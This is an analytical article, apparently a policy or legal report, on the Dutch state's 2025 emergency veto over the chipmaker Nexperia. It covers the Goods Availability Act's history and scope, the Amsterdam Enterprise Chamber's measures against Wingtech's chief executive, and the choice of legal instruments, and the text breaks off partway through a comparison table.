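# The Dutch intervention at Nexperia and what it shows about emergency control of technology firms, AI companies included

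## Nexperia, its Chinese owner and the events of 2025 and 2026

Nexperia is a semiconductor company based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. It makes simple chips in very large numbers, and the Chinese company Wingtech Technology has controlled it since 2019. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch Minister of Economic Affairs, Vincent Karremans, used an emergency law from 1952, the Goods Availability Act (the Act), to give himself a veto over the company's decisions. A week later a court in Amsterdam suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and took away most of Wingtech's votes. By then China had barred exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and carmakers were soon short of chips. The minister suspended his order after 50 days. As of December 2026, the court's measures remain in force, and Nexperia and Wingtech are fighting each other in Dutch and Chinese courts.

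The Dutch state had a veto at Nexperia, but it acquired no shares and did not run the company. A court changed who was in charge in a separate case. The court's measures remained in place when the state suspended its order in November 2025, so Wingtech did not regain control then. Press reports often say, wrongly, that the state seized control of Nexperia and later gave it back. Morningstar's *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* has this mistake in its headline, although the story explains further down why Wingtech did not regain control.

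### What Nexperia makes and who has owned it

Much of Nexperia's range consists of discretes, which are single components, such as a diode or transistor, packaged individually. A diode lets current through in one direction and a transistor switches or amplifies it, and almost anything with a battery or a motor needs some of each. The company also makes small analog and logic chips. In an August 2025 factsheet, Nexperia (2025) reported more than 15,000 products, over 110 billion pieces made a year, 12,500 employees and 2024 revenue of $2.06 billion, or a little under two cents per piece. Revenue in 2025 was almost the same, at $2.04 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026).

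Such products are usually called "legacy" chips. Karremans told parliament on 19 November 2025, in the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), that this is an informal label for fairly simple chips with basic functions and little computing power, usually made with older processes. AI and smartphone chips are the opposite. He also called Nexperia the last producer with capacity in Europe for legacy chips, a claim that is hard to check because the label is so loose. There was evidence for his narrower point that a good part of European industry depends on Nexperia's chips, since shortages had already halted production at some companies by the time he wrote.

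According to Nexperia's *Company Timeline*, the business dates back to the 1920s, when Philips, the Dutch electronics group, bought the radio valve makers Valvo of Hamburg and Mullard of London. Philips started on semiconductors in Nijmegen in the mid-1950s. It opened its first Asian packaging plant in the Philippines in the 1980s and added plants in Malaysia and the Chinese province of Guangdong in the 1990s. The Guangdong plant, which is at the centre of the present dispute, was therefore running about twenty years before Nexperia had a Chinese owner.

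In 2006 Philips spun off its chip division as NXP. Ten years later NXP (2016) announced that it would sell its Standard Products business, which made simple chips, to two Chinese investment firms, JAC Capital and Wise Road Capital, for about $2.75 billion. The sale included about 11,000 employees, the factories and the patents, and needed clearance from American, European and Chinese authorities. From 2017 the business operated under the name Nexperia.

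In 2018 Wingtech agreed to buy out most of the investors, a deal that would give it an indirect holding of 75.86 percent, according to MWEE's *Chinese smartphone contract manufacturer buys Nexperia for $3.6bn*. The Shanghai-listed company was then best known for assembling smartphones for other brands, including Huawei and Xiaomi. It obtained its controlling stake in December 2019 and owned all of Nexperia by the end of 2020. It paid more than CNY 30 billion in total, or about $4.5 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Wingtech holds the shares through a subsidiary, Yuching Holding.

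When the controlling stake changed hands, Nexperia (2019) promised that it would remain an independent company under Dutch law with the same management. By 2025, its chief executive was Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder and controlling shareholder. He also owned a plant in Shanghai that did business with Nexperia, as Sterling and Meijer reported for Reuters, and the Dutch court case arose from that conflict of interest.

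### Two stages of production on two continents

Nexperia makes its silicon wafers, thin discs that each carry a large number of identical components, mostly in Hamburg and Manchester. This stage is called front-end production. The company then usually ships the wafers to Asia for back-end production, which involves cutting them into separate chips, packaging the chips and testing them. The back-end plants are in Dongguan in Guangdong, China, Seremban in Malaysia and Cabuyao in the Philippines.

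Nexperia's European and Asian plants are of little use without each other, because the Asian plants cut wafers made in Europe and customers cannot use uncut wafers. Before the dispute, about 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments came from just one of the Asian plants, in Dongguan, according to the head of its Chinese unit, cited in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). That unit has since sided with Wingtech and has a reason to overstate its importance, but the shortages of late 2025 are consistent with a figure of that size.

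Whoever controls Dongguan can therefore stop most deliveries, and whoever controls Hamburg and Manchester can cut off Dongguan's supply of wafers. Karremans thought this mutual dependence worth keeping. He said he feared that Zhang would move the front-end stage out of Europe too, which would end China's dependence on Europe and leave Europe dependent on China for the whole chain.

The dependence comes from the way Philips, NXP and their successors laid out the factories. Neither side had a substitute ready in the autumn of 2025, but each can work around the dependence with time and money, and both have started. The Chinese unit began looking for other sources of wafers in the last quarter of 2025. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and buying more from outside manufacturers, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

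### The minister's veto and the court's measures

Karremans addressed his order to the Nexperia group (Nexperia Holding B.V. and Nexperia B.V.), not to Zhang personally. The Government of the Netherlands (2025) announced that he could block or reverse company decisions that might harm the business, its future as a Dutch and European company, or the supply chain. According to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), the company needed the government's explicit permission to relocate parts of itself, dismiss existing executives or take certain other decisions. The order was to last at most a year. Karremans told parliament that it required ordinary production and exports to continue.

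He described the state's role as that of a supervisor and called reports of a takeover incorrect. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and a minister who can stop a company from moving a factory or firing a manager has considerable power over it, though only to block decisions. By his account, the order gave him no say in who should be chief executive and no part in the daily business.

The changes at the top came from the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears disputes about how Dutch companies are run. On 1 October 2025, the day after the order, several Nexperia directors asked it to open inquiry proceedings. In this procedure the court can order an investigation of a company and, while the case lasts, impose temporary steps known as immediate measures. It imposed three:

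- It suspended Zhang as a director, which also ended his time as chief executive. The finance chief, Stefan Tilger, took over for the interim.
- It appointed a temporary non-executive director, Guido Dierick, with a decisive vote.
- It transferred all of the shares except one to an independent administrator.

Legally, the transfer falls short of expropriation, the word Wingtech has used about later plans for its stake. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal explained in *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* that Yuching Holding still owns the shares but has lost its majority of votes for the duration of the case. The court left one share out of the transfer so that Yuching could still attend shareholders' meetings and see shareholder information.

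The minister's order and the court's measures were entirely separate in law. The minister has said this repeatedly, and the court stated in February 2026 that his order played no role in its ruling. In practice they were connected in several ways. The directors went to court within a day of the order, the state joined the case as an interested party to explain why it had acted, and Karremans later cited the court's measures as one reason he could suspend his order. Wingtech has treated the two as one campaign and demanded that the ministry withdraw its support for the court case. However, only the Enterprise Chamber, not the ministry, can lift the court's measures, at the request of a party.

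### The sequence of events

The United States acted before the Netherlands did. It put Wingtech on its Entity List on 2 December 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The list, kept by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, names foreign parties that the department considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to supply them, and the bureau usually starts from a presumption that it will refuse (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The listing did not at first affect Nexperia, which was a separate company and not on the list. In September 2025, the bureau issued its affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed firms. Wingtech owned all of Nexperia, so the rule covered it. The bureau has since suspended the rule, for now until 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry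 and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

Most of the 2026 events covered here are lawsuits. Wingtech has sued in Dongguan, and Nexperia has sued in Amsterdam, seeking an estimated $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and Nexperia's former Chinese subsidiaries, as Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reported. Wingtech disputes the allegations and the sum, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

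| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2024 | The US Commerce Department puts Wingtech on the Entity List | Baker McKenzie |
| 29 September 2025 | The department issues the affiliates rule, which covers Nexperia | Nexperia |
| 30 September 2025 | The minister gives the order and keeps it confidential | Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs |
| 1 October 2025 | Nexperia directors petition the Enterprise Chamber | Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs |
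| 4 October 2025 | China's Ministry of Commerce bars Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished components | Nexperia |
| 7 October 2025 | After an emergency hearing, the Enterprise Chamber rules that Zhang is suspended and Wingtech's votes go to an administrator | Nexperia |
| 12 October 2025 | Third parties disclose the order, and the minister confirms it the same day | Letter to parliament, 14 October 2025 |
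| 1 November 2025 | The US and China announce arrangements for exports of Nexperia chips to resume | Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs |
| 10 November 2025 | The US suspends the affiliates rule for a year | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 19 November 2025 | The minister suspends the order | Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs |
| 11 February 2026 | The Enterprise Chamber orders an investigation of Nexperia and keeps its immediate measures | Sterling and Meijer |
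| May 2026 | Wingtech sues Nexperia and its managers in Dongguan for CNY 8 billion ($1.2 billion) and the return of control | Yicai Global |
| August 2026 | Wingtech announces that the Dongguan court has frozen about CNY 2.1 billion of assets belonging to Nexperia and its sister company ITEC | Yicai Global |
| 2 November 2026 | The Dongguan court issues a ruling that Wingtech could use to block sales of Nexperia's assets and patents | Evertiq |
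| 4 November 2026 | Wingtech discloses Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit in Amsterdam | Global Times |
| 11 November 2026 | The Enterprise Chamber forbids Wingtech to obstruct Nexperia and orders it to withdraw two of its Chinese claims, with fines of up to €300 million | Evertiq |
| 1 December 2026 | Evertiq reports Nexperia's late 2025 accounts, which leave out five Chinese subsidiaries that it no longer controls | Evertiq |

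The six events from the affiliates rule to the disclosure of the order took place over thirteen days, and the public learned of them out of sequence. China imposed its export ban four days after the order and eight days before the order became public. Karremans told parliament in the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) of 14 October that he had said nothing because the matter was commercially sensitive. He added that he had acted on no other country's instructions, which he needed to make clear because the American rule had come one day before his order.

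The American, Dutch and Chinese governments all imposed measures and later eased them. Sterling and Meijer wrote in February 2026 that the measures had been "retracted", which is a little strong. Washington put its rule on hold. Karremans suspended his order but still required Nexperia to tell him when it moves equipment or knowledge between its sites. As he described it in November 2025, China was letting companies apply for exemptions from a ban that still stood.

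The ruling of 11 November 2026 has settled little so far. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The ruling also allows the court-appointed officials at Nexperia to ask investors whether they would buy a minority or majority stake. The officials say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's holding, but they argue that returning control to Wingtech would endanger the company, partly because of export controls in countries where it does business. The American affiliates rule is based on ownership, and the Dutch court has transferred only voting rights, so Nexperia will meet the 50 percent test as it did in September 2025 if the suspension of the rule ends on 10 January 2027.

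## What the Goods Availability Act allows a minister to order

Karremans based his veto at Nexperia on a single article of the Goods Availability Act. Article 2 lets a minister order whoever holds a good to leave it unchanged, change it, stop using it up or keep it in repair, if the minister judges the order necessary to keep goods available in preparation for emergencies. No minister had used this power before 30 September 2025, according to the Dutch law firm Loyens & Loeff, so no earlier dispute had tested the article's wording. Anyone judging the order has to rely on the text and on what the governments of 1952 and 2004 told parliament about it.

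### What the drafters feared in 1952

The Act dates from the early Cold War, when parliament also passed laws on civil defence and on evacuating the population. In a memorandum to the lower house (Tweede Kamer, *Bescherming van de bevolking, enz*), the government justified the Act by saying that ministers already had two ways to secure goods for a war, but neither was good enough.

A 1939 law let ministers demand information, inspect businesses, and make firms hold stocks or plan to relocate. Apart from the stockholding requirement, these powers did little to secure goods. Requisition secured much more, because the state took over the use or ownership of the goods, but it was hard to time. If the government requisitioned early, it would have to pay for large quantities of goods and then store, manage and maintain them, but if it waited, all sorts of goods might become unavailable for the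 war effort.

The Act avoids both problems. The owner keeps the goods and continues to look after them, but the minister can forbid moving, altering or consuming them. The government stressed that an order transfers no rights to the state. It accepted that an owner could still lose a lot of money, so the Act provides for compensation.

The government planned to revise the requisition law before 15 February 1953 and then either rewrite or repeal the Act. The Act was still in force in 2025, when Karremans became the first minister to use it.

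### Goods, holders and four kinds of order

The Staatsblad, the Dutch journal of laws, published the Act's original text as *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952). Article 1 defines goods as all things, movable or immovable, tangible or intangible. The government included intangible things to give the Act the widest possible scope. Orders go to "rights holders", meaning any person or body that owns, possesses or uses a good, or has it for some other reason. A company that only leases a machine is therefore a rights holder.

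Under Article 2, a minister can order a rights holder:

- not to change a good, its condition, its location or the way it is used, and not to let others do so, without the minister's written permission;
- to make changes that the order describes, or to let the minister make them;
- not to use up or process a good without written permission;
- to maintain a good properly.

The ban on changes matters most for a company like Nexperia. A minister can forbid all changes or only those on a list, and then allow exceptions one at a time, which amounts to a veto. The ban also covers location and use, so it can stop a company from shipping a machine abroad or switching a production line to another product.

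The government pointed out in 1952 that a minister cannot use Article 2 to make anyone consume or process goods. On that reading, a minister could forbid a chipmaker to cut up its wafers but could not order it to do so. Compulsory production is covered by a different law, the Distribution Act. A clause parliament added to that law in 2004 lets the minister order a business to make and deliver specified goods.

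Orders can also apply outside the Kingdom. The drafters were thinking of cargo that might be at sea when the minister wanted to secure it, or already in a foreign port, where the order could take effect with the local government's help if necessary. Karremans relied on company structure instead. He explained in written answers to a member of parliament (Oualhadj and Karremans, *Vragen van het lid Oualhadj (D66) aan de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025) that the order could protect means of production even outside the EU, because Nexperia's head office controls its subsidiaries and plants. This works as long as the head office obeys the minister and the subsidiaries obey the head office. Karremans acknowledged this when he added that the cooperation of Nexperia's board was very important.

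An order also binds later holders of the goods, and the current holder must tell the next one about it. A company therefore cannot escape an order by selling its machines to a sister company. The rule is much less effective against a buyer abroad, whom Dutch officials may be unable to reach.

Under the 1952 text, the minister must publish a general order (one addressed to a whole class of holders) in the government gazette. An order to a particular holder only needs to be delivered, which helps explain how the Nexperia order could stay secret for twelve days.

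Any minister can give an order, but all except the Minister of Economic Affairs need that minister's agreement. Karremans held that post, so the requirement did not apply to his order. If orders conflict, one given by the defence minister for military purposes takes priority.

### Inspection, enforcement and penalties

Parliament added Article 2a ten years later, in Staatsblad's *Wet van 5 juli 1962* (1962). It lets a minister require a holder to hand over a good temporarily so that officials can examine its condition or suitability. The examination must be for preparing or complying with an Article 2 order. A minister who does not know whether a machine would be useful in an emergency can therefore have it examined before deciding whether to issue such an order. The Minister of Economic Affairs receives a copy of the examination order but does not have to agree to it. The rule that binds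 later holders also applies, but parliament left out the sentence about places outside the Kingdom.

Article 7 lets ministers appoint people to supervise compliance. Under the 1952 text, these supervisors could demand any document they thought they needed and enter any premises, with police help if necessary. People with a professional duty of confidentiality could refuse to show documents covered by that duty. Supervisors needed a special written order from a minister to enter a home against the occupant's will. The government expected more from regular checks than from prosecution, since the goods might have disappeared by the time investigators arrived. Article 7 remains the basis for supervision, and Karremans cited it in the *Aanwijzingsbesluit toezichthoudende ambtenaren Wet beschikbaarheid goederen* (Staatscourant, 2025) when he appointed officials to supervise compliance with Articles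 2 and 2a.

If a holder disobeyed, Article 8 allowed the minister to undo the breach, or do what the holder had failed to do, and charge the holder for the cost. The minister could use the holder's own equipment, plant and vehicles, and the holder's staff had to help. At a factory, for example, officials could have told the company's engineers to put a machine back where it came from. The minister had to give a written warning first, except in urgent cases. The state could collect its costs without going to court, but collection stopped if the holder contested the claim within 30 days.

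Breaching an order also carried criminal penalties. In 1952 the maximum was two years in prison or a fine of 100,000 guilders for a deliberate breach, and six months or 10,000 guilders for a negligent one. The same maximums applied to people who obstructed an order, staff who refused to help and holders who did not tell their successors about the order. If a company committed the offence, prosecutors were to pursue whoever had given the instructions or been in charge. Under the 1962 amendment, breaching an Article 2a order was a lesser offence, punishable by at most a month's detention or a fine of 1,000 guilders.

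These are the original terms, and some are certainly out of date. Parliament streamlined inspectors' powers across Dutch law in the 1990s, the guilder no longer exists, and modern Dutch statutes set fines by category. The order of priorities is more informative than the sums. The drafters wanted officials to watch the goods first, then recover them, and prosecute during or after the recovery.

### From war to emergencies

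The 1952 version of Article 2 dealt with keeping goods available in case of war, danger of war, or extraordinary circumstances related to or connected with these. It therefore did not cover emergencies that had nothing to do with war. A small amendment, Staatsblad's *Wet van 24 Februari 1955* (1955), left this scope unchanged and provided only that measures for military defence under any other law override measures under the Act.

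By 2004, Article 2 no longer referred to war and read "in case of extraordinary circumstances". The change very probably came with a large reform in 1996, which put that term into most Dutch emergency laws. Parliament then replaced the phrase with "in preparation for emergencies" and gave the Act its present short title, in Staatsblad's *Wet van 2 december 2004* (2004). Karremans used the new wording when he summarised the Act in his decree of 30 September 2025.

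In a 2004 memorandum, Tweede Kamer's *Modernisering noodwetgeving Verkeer en Waterstaat en Economische Zaken*, the government explained why the Act refers to "emergencies" rather than "extraordinary circumstances". It described the Act as a law for conserving things ahead of a scarcity crisis, not as an emergency law. "Extraordinary circumstances" has a fixed legal meaning in the Netherlands, as the threshold for using emergency powers. The government chose "emergencies" as an ordinary factual word because preparing for scarcity does not always require those powers.

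It presented this as a clarification, which was partly true. The old wording could mean either that the extraordinary circumstances had to exist already or that the goods had to be available if such circumstances came about. The new wording allows only the second reading, but it also covers less drastic events. A minister no longer has to be preparing for something like a war, or for anything else that meets the legal threshold for emergency powers, because a shortage can be enough.

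### No declared emergency, judge or vote

The Dutch government must activate most emergency powers before it can use them. Under a standard clause, found in the Transport Emergency Act and the Ports Emergency Act among others (Staatsblad 1996), this requires a royal decree on the proposal of the prime minister. The government must then immediately send the lower house a bill on whether the powers should stay active, and must deactivate them if parliament rejects the bill. The Distribution Act has such a clause too, and in 2004 parliament extended it to the new power to order production. Parliament did not add a similar clause to the Goods Availability Act.

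A Minister of Economic Affairs can therefore give an order without a declared emergency, a royal decree or a judge's prior consent. Parliament does not vote on the order before or after it is given. The 1952 text also sets no maximum duration, so Karremans himself chose the one-year limit at Nexperia.

This fits badly with the government's own reasoning in the Tweede Kamer memorandum of 2004. The government wrote that lawmakers had repeatedly tried and always failed to define emergencies exactly, because nobody can specify in advance which power will be needed when. The memorandum therefore accepts vague terms and relies on procedure for protection, either a formal decision to activate the powers or an account to parliament after their use. The Goods Availability Act uses a vague term but requires no formal decision, so the only one of these protections left is the account to parliament afterwards.

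This seems defensible when the order covers a warehouse full of copper. An order to leave things as they are is milder than requisition, and a public debate beforehand would warn the owner to move the goods. Those reasons are less convincing when an order covers many of a multinational company's important decisions for up to a year.

### Did the Nexperia order meet the conditions?

The law firm Loyens & Loeff called the use of the Act highly exceptional and distinguished it from investment screening, the review of takeovers on security grounds. It listed the conditions in Article 2 without disputing that Karremans had met them. But while the order has a fairly solid legal basis for factories, machines and patents, its basis for personnel is weaker, and it is debatable whether Karremans was preparing for an emergency.

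Article 1 defines goods very broadly. Nexperia's factories, machines and stocks of chips are tangible goods, and its patents are intangible ones. The definition raises the question of whether an AI company's model weights would be goods too. In 2004 the government was unsure whether electricity counted as a good outside criminal law, so it had parliament amend the Distribution Act to remove the doubt. A law about goods does not cover services such as programming. The government also recalled that, before 2000, no statute would have let it order programmers to repair computer systems that could not handle the new date.

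The Nexperia order covered more than goods. According to Loyens & Loeff, it barred changes to the company's assets, intellectual property, business operations and personnel. People are not goods under any definition, so Karremans's best argument for including personnel would be that a plant's managers and engineers determine how the plant is used, and a minister can forbid changes in use. Know-how needs a similar argument, because an engineer's experience is not an intangible thing, even if a written production recipe arguably is. This reasoning is plausible for the people who keep the factories running, but weak for a personnel decision that has little to do with running the factories.

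The D66 MP Oualhadj asked Karremans which objective criteria he had used to decide that the order was about keeping goods available. Karremans replied that his ministry had received concrete indications that the chief executive was moving production and money to a foreign party outside the Nexperia group. He saw this as a direct risk to production, knowledge and intellectual property in Europe. If the indications were right, the case resembles what the Act's drafters feared in 1952, that goods would disappear before the state could secure them.

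Bad management alone would not have been enough. Karremans seems to have understood this, since in the same answers Oualhadj and Karremans distinguish the interest of the company, which guides the Enterprise Chamber, from the public interest in keeping the means of chip production in and for the Netherlands and Europe. A transfer that makes commercial sense for Nexperia could still take production out of Europe, and a conflict of interest in its leadership might harm the company without threatening the availability of any goods.

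The Act allows orders that apply abroad, and it does not specify where the goods must be or who must benefit from them. Dutch industry can need chips made abroad as much as chips made in the Netherlands. The fact that Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester therefore seems a weak objection to using the Act.

A better objection is that the order required ordinary production to continue, but making chips is a form of processing, which the Tweede Kamer memorandum of 1952 excludes from what a minister can demand. The minister could answer that he was only forbidding Nexperia to change how it used its plants. This answer works for a factory that is already running, but it would not have worked if he had told Nexperia to raise output or start a new product.

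### Which emergency?

Karremans did not name a particular emergency in his answers to Oualhadj. He argued that without the order, Europe would have lost its last capacity and expertise for this type of chip, and that the risk to supply rises sharply once the mutual dependence with Asia becomes one-sided. This is a serious worry, but it concerns Europe's strategic position over several years, and acting on it does not obviously count as preparing for an emergency.

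On a narrow reading, an emergency must be more acute. The Act's original long title still refers to war and the danger of war, because the 2004 amendment changed Article 2 but not the title. *Schaarste algemeen* (ten Dam, 2025), a handbook for Dutch crisis managers, also supports this reading, since its examples of general scarcity include fuel, food, drinking water and electricity. Losing almost any factory, including a chip factory, makes a future shortage more likely, so the condition would rule out very little if a slightly higher risk of scarcity were enough.

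The wide reading has more support in the legislative history. Article 2 requires preparation for an emergency, and preparation normally happens before there is one. The government also wrote in 2004 that Dutch crisis policy was no longer based on the cause of a crisis but on the interest under threat. The government counted economic security as one of four vital interests. Energy, transport, telecommunications and payments formed the core of economic security, and the government deliberately left the rest undefined. On this view, it does not matter that the threat at Nexperia came from a chief executive rather than an army.

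Karremans's own decree also supports the wide reading, but it is weak evidence. Its explanatory note, in the Staatscourant, describes orders from the Minister of Economic Affairs as generally relating to economic security, as a part of national security. Karremans signed the decree on the day he gave the order, so it shows how he understood the Act rather than what parliament meant by it.

The wide reading is probably better, but a minister relying on it should still be able to explain how the threatened loss could lead to a seriously damaging shortage. The government of 2004 was writing about scarcity, so wanting to keep an industry in Europe is not enough. Nexperia passes this test more easily than most companies. China's export ban, not a transfer of factories, caused the shortages of late 2025, but they showed how quickly industry runs into trouble without Nexperia's chips.

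### How much is left to the minister

Article 2 requires an order to be necessary in the minister's own judgement. The government introduced this wording on 13 May 1952, in a late set of changes to the bill, *Bescherming van de bevolking, enz*. When a law is worded this way, Dutch courts are usually reluctant to replace the minister's assessment with their own. But the minister must judge whether the order is necessary to keep goods available, and cannot pursue some other aim. The minister also needs facts to support that judgement, and under general Dutch administrative law the harm an order does must be proportionate to its purpose.

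The MP Oualhadj asked Karremans what the criteria for the Nexperia order were, what framework the ministry applied to other strategic companies, what would lead it to use such an order again, and whether it would share its criteria with parliament, confidentially if necessary. Karremans answered the first question with the facts of the case. For the rest, he referred to earlier policy letters on strategic dependence and wrote that the Act was for very exceptional circumstances, when other legal means were insufficient to protect Dutch and European interests.

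That last condition restricts the minister and resembles the requirement in Dutch emergency law that ordinary powers must have proved inadequate before a minister uses extraordinary ones. But the government of 2004 classified the Goods Availability Act as a non-emergency law, and Article 2 contains no such requirement. The condition is a policy that a later minister could change. It also does not specify which goods are important enough or how likely a shortage has to be, which is what another company would most need to know.

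## Deciding to intervene and choosing the legal instrument

In his exchange with Oualhadj, the minister, Karremans, told parliament that his officials had considered several measures and found the Act the only suitable and proportionate one, but he did not name the others. A comparison with the likely alternatives mostly supports his claim, because no other power he held would have worked within days. The evidence that led him to act so quickly is harder to judge because most of it is still secret.

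### Nearly two years of talks

Nexperia itself opened talks with the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs at the end of 2023. By then its Chinese ownership was causing it problems. Britain had forced the company to sell a chip factory in Newport, Wales, and Germany had excluded it from subsidies, according to a timeline the ministry sent to parliament on 2 December 2025. Van Gerven (2025) wrote in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* that Nexperia's managers wanted help gaining recognition as a Dutch semiconductor company.

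The ministry calls the worries of that time "perceived" security concerns, which leaves open whether they were justified. In a debate on 4 December 2025, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Beleid en keuzes van de minister van EZ omtrent Nexperia*, the MP Kops asked what they were. Karremans answered that customers in particular had been uneasy about a supplier with a 100 percent Chinese shareholder. There had also been fears of knowledge leaks and risky dependencies, but no sign yet that production was moving.

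The two sides never published a draft agreement. Karremans told MPs only that it included measures to stop knowledge leaking, for example to China. Some options required the Chinese government's consent, so Dutch officials began talking to the Chinese authorities in July 2025. Karremans also met Zhang.

Accounts of these talks differ. Karremans, in his letter of 14 October 2025 for the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, described them as progressing quickly. Van Gerven, drawing on the court's ruling, reported that Zhang had resisted changes that would have let Nexperia qualify as a fully Dutch entity and escape new American restrictions. Both may be right, if the managers negotiated sincerely but Zhang, their chief executive, did not intend to make the changes. Karremans came close to saying this in December, when he complained that Zhang had chosen another route without the ministry's knowledge.

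### Twelve days in September

According to its timeline, the ministry received its first reports on 18 September 2025 that money, technology and knowledge, including intellectual property rights, were improperly going to a foreign entity outside the Nexperia group. Zhang controlled this entity and owned most of it, so it was presumably his plant in Shanghai. There were also advanced plans to close Nexperia's European factories and research sites, or greatly reduce their role, once enough knowledge and resources had left.

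More indications arrived over the following days. On 25 September, Karremans decided in principle to intervene and contacted the prime minister, the deputy prime ministers, the ministers of foreign affairs and defence, and the state secretary for foreign trade. He gave the order on 30 September, twelve days after the first report.

The minister told MPs that the evidence was overwhelming and that he had seen it himself. He would not describe it, because doing so could harm national security and endanger sources. Some MPs had received a confidential briefing, but the chair opened the debate by reminding them not to use anything from it. Parliament therefore had to question him in public without discussing his main evidence.

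Bloomberg Government's *Nexperia Ex-CEO Plan to Move Machines Spurred Dutch Seizure* (2025) reports that Zhang planned to ship machines from sites in Germany and the UK and to transfer patents from the Netherlands to China. This matches the minister's account, but Bloomberg's sources were anonymous people close to the situation. They may be the same people who informed the ministry, or officials who had read its files, so the article is weak independent confirmation.

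Karremans also said that the Enterprise Chamber had reached the same conclusion almost immediately, which is only partly true. The judges found reasons to doubt how Zhang was running Nexperia. This makes the allegations more credible, but a conflict of interest does not prove that there was a plan to empty the European factories.

Minister Karremans's descriptions vary on whether production capacity was already being moved. In October he wrote of an improper transfer of production capacity. In the December debate he spoke of patents and money moving, and of Zhang wanting to move production capacity eventually. Two weeks later he again wrote that production was moving. The difference matters because the Act is about keeping goods available. Machines had probably not left Europe, at least on any scale. In his letter of 19 November for the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, Karremans argued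 that front-end production would soon have disappeared from Europe without the order, and Bloomberg's sources also described intentions.

His statements about Wingtech also seem to conflict. In November he wrote that Zhang had acted against the interests of the shareholders, and in December that the shareholder had supported the changes. Both statements could be true if Zhang was moving value from Nexperia to a company of his own. Zhang controlled Wingtech and could expect its support, while Wingtech's other investors would have borne part of the loss.

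Wingtech denies wrongdoing. In October 2025 it called the Dutch intervention excessive and attributed it to geopolitical bias, and it has since rejected the allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit. The talks, Zhang's conflict of interest and the American warnings are documented, but the public still depends heavily on the minister's word for the transfers and the plans to close sites. The investigation that the Enterprise Chamber ordered in February 2026 should establish more.

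### Did Washington cause the intervention?

Months earlier, at a meeting on 12 June 2025, officials of the US Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation had told Dutch officials it was "problematic" that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang, was "still the same Chinese owner". The Enterprise Chamber's ruling quotes the minutes of that meeting, as Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025) reported. Nexperia might lose access to the American market if Zhang stayed. The Americans also wanted greater separation between Nexperia and Wingtech, according to Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025).

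Some analysts had expected pressure even before that. In March 2025, six months before the order, Goujon and Bouchaud (2025) described an unspoken American mission to recover strategic assets from Chinese owners in *The Clawback*, a note for the research firm Rhodium Group. They predicted that Washington would push The Hague "to finish the job on the Nexperia clawback", as quoted by van Gerven (2025) in *Nexperia-gate*. They inferred the policy from a pattern of behaviour and acknowledged that no speech or policy document set it out.

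The timing also looks suspicious, since the order came a day after the affiliates rule. After reading the court's report, the MP Dassen said he found it almost unimaginable that the United States had not been actively involved. Lawyers at Morgan Lewis went further and called the Dutch action "US-induced", although they also wrongly believed the order itself had suspended Zhang.

In October Karremans denied that he had consulted other countries or taken instructions from them. In December he confirmed that talks with the Americans had taken place in the summer, but said they had put absolutely no pressure on him to intervene. He said he told both Washington and Beijing about the order almost immediately after giving it. He told Washington because the affiliates rule would affect Nexperia, and Beijing because the Netherlands follows a "no surprises" policy towards China.

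The ministry's timeline supports him, since it puts the first reports eleven days before the affiliates rule and the decision in principle four days before it. The timeline is not conclusive, because it was compiled two months later, when the ministry was already under criticism. Before they saw the text of the rule, officials who had heard the June warning could also have expected American restrictions to reach Nexperia.

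The content of the order is better evidence for Karremans. The Americans wanted a new chief executive and more distance from Wingtech. The order left Zhang in his post and let Wingtech keep all its shares and votes, so by itself it gave the Americans neither. It also did not help Nexperia escape the affiliates rule.

However, the state then went to court and supported the directors who wanted Zhang suspended, which was the change the Americans had asked for in June. Karremans said the state did so because the threat came from Zhang's conduct and suspending him would remove it. If the reports about Zhang were accurate, that is enough to explain the state's support, but the American demand may also have made his removal more attractive.

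The public evidence suggests that the US government helped create the crisis but did not direct the Dutch response. It made Chinese control a liability for Nexperia and told Dutch officials which executive it saw as an obstacle. Nothing published so far shows that it requested the order or knew of it beforehand. Karremans can truthfully say that he consulted nobody about the order, but that leaves out much of what led up to it.

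American policy may also have influenced Zhang. An owner who expects restrictions on a European subsidiary has a reason to move its technology out before they take effect. Nobody has shown that Zhang reasoned this way. If he did, that would explain why the alleged transfers and the American rule came so close together without coordination between The Hague and Washington.

### Five possible instruments

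Karremans had at least four alternatives to consider besides the Act. The table compares them as they applied to Nexperia in September 2025.

| Instrument | Speed | Scope at Nexperia | Proof needed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment screening | Weeks to months | New acquisitions, so not Wingtech's purchase in 2019 | A risk to national security from the deal | Conditions on the deal or a ban |
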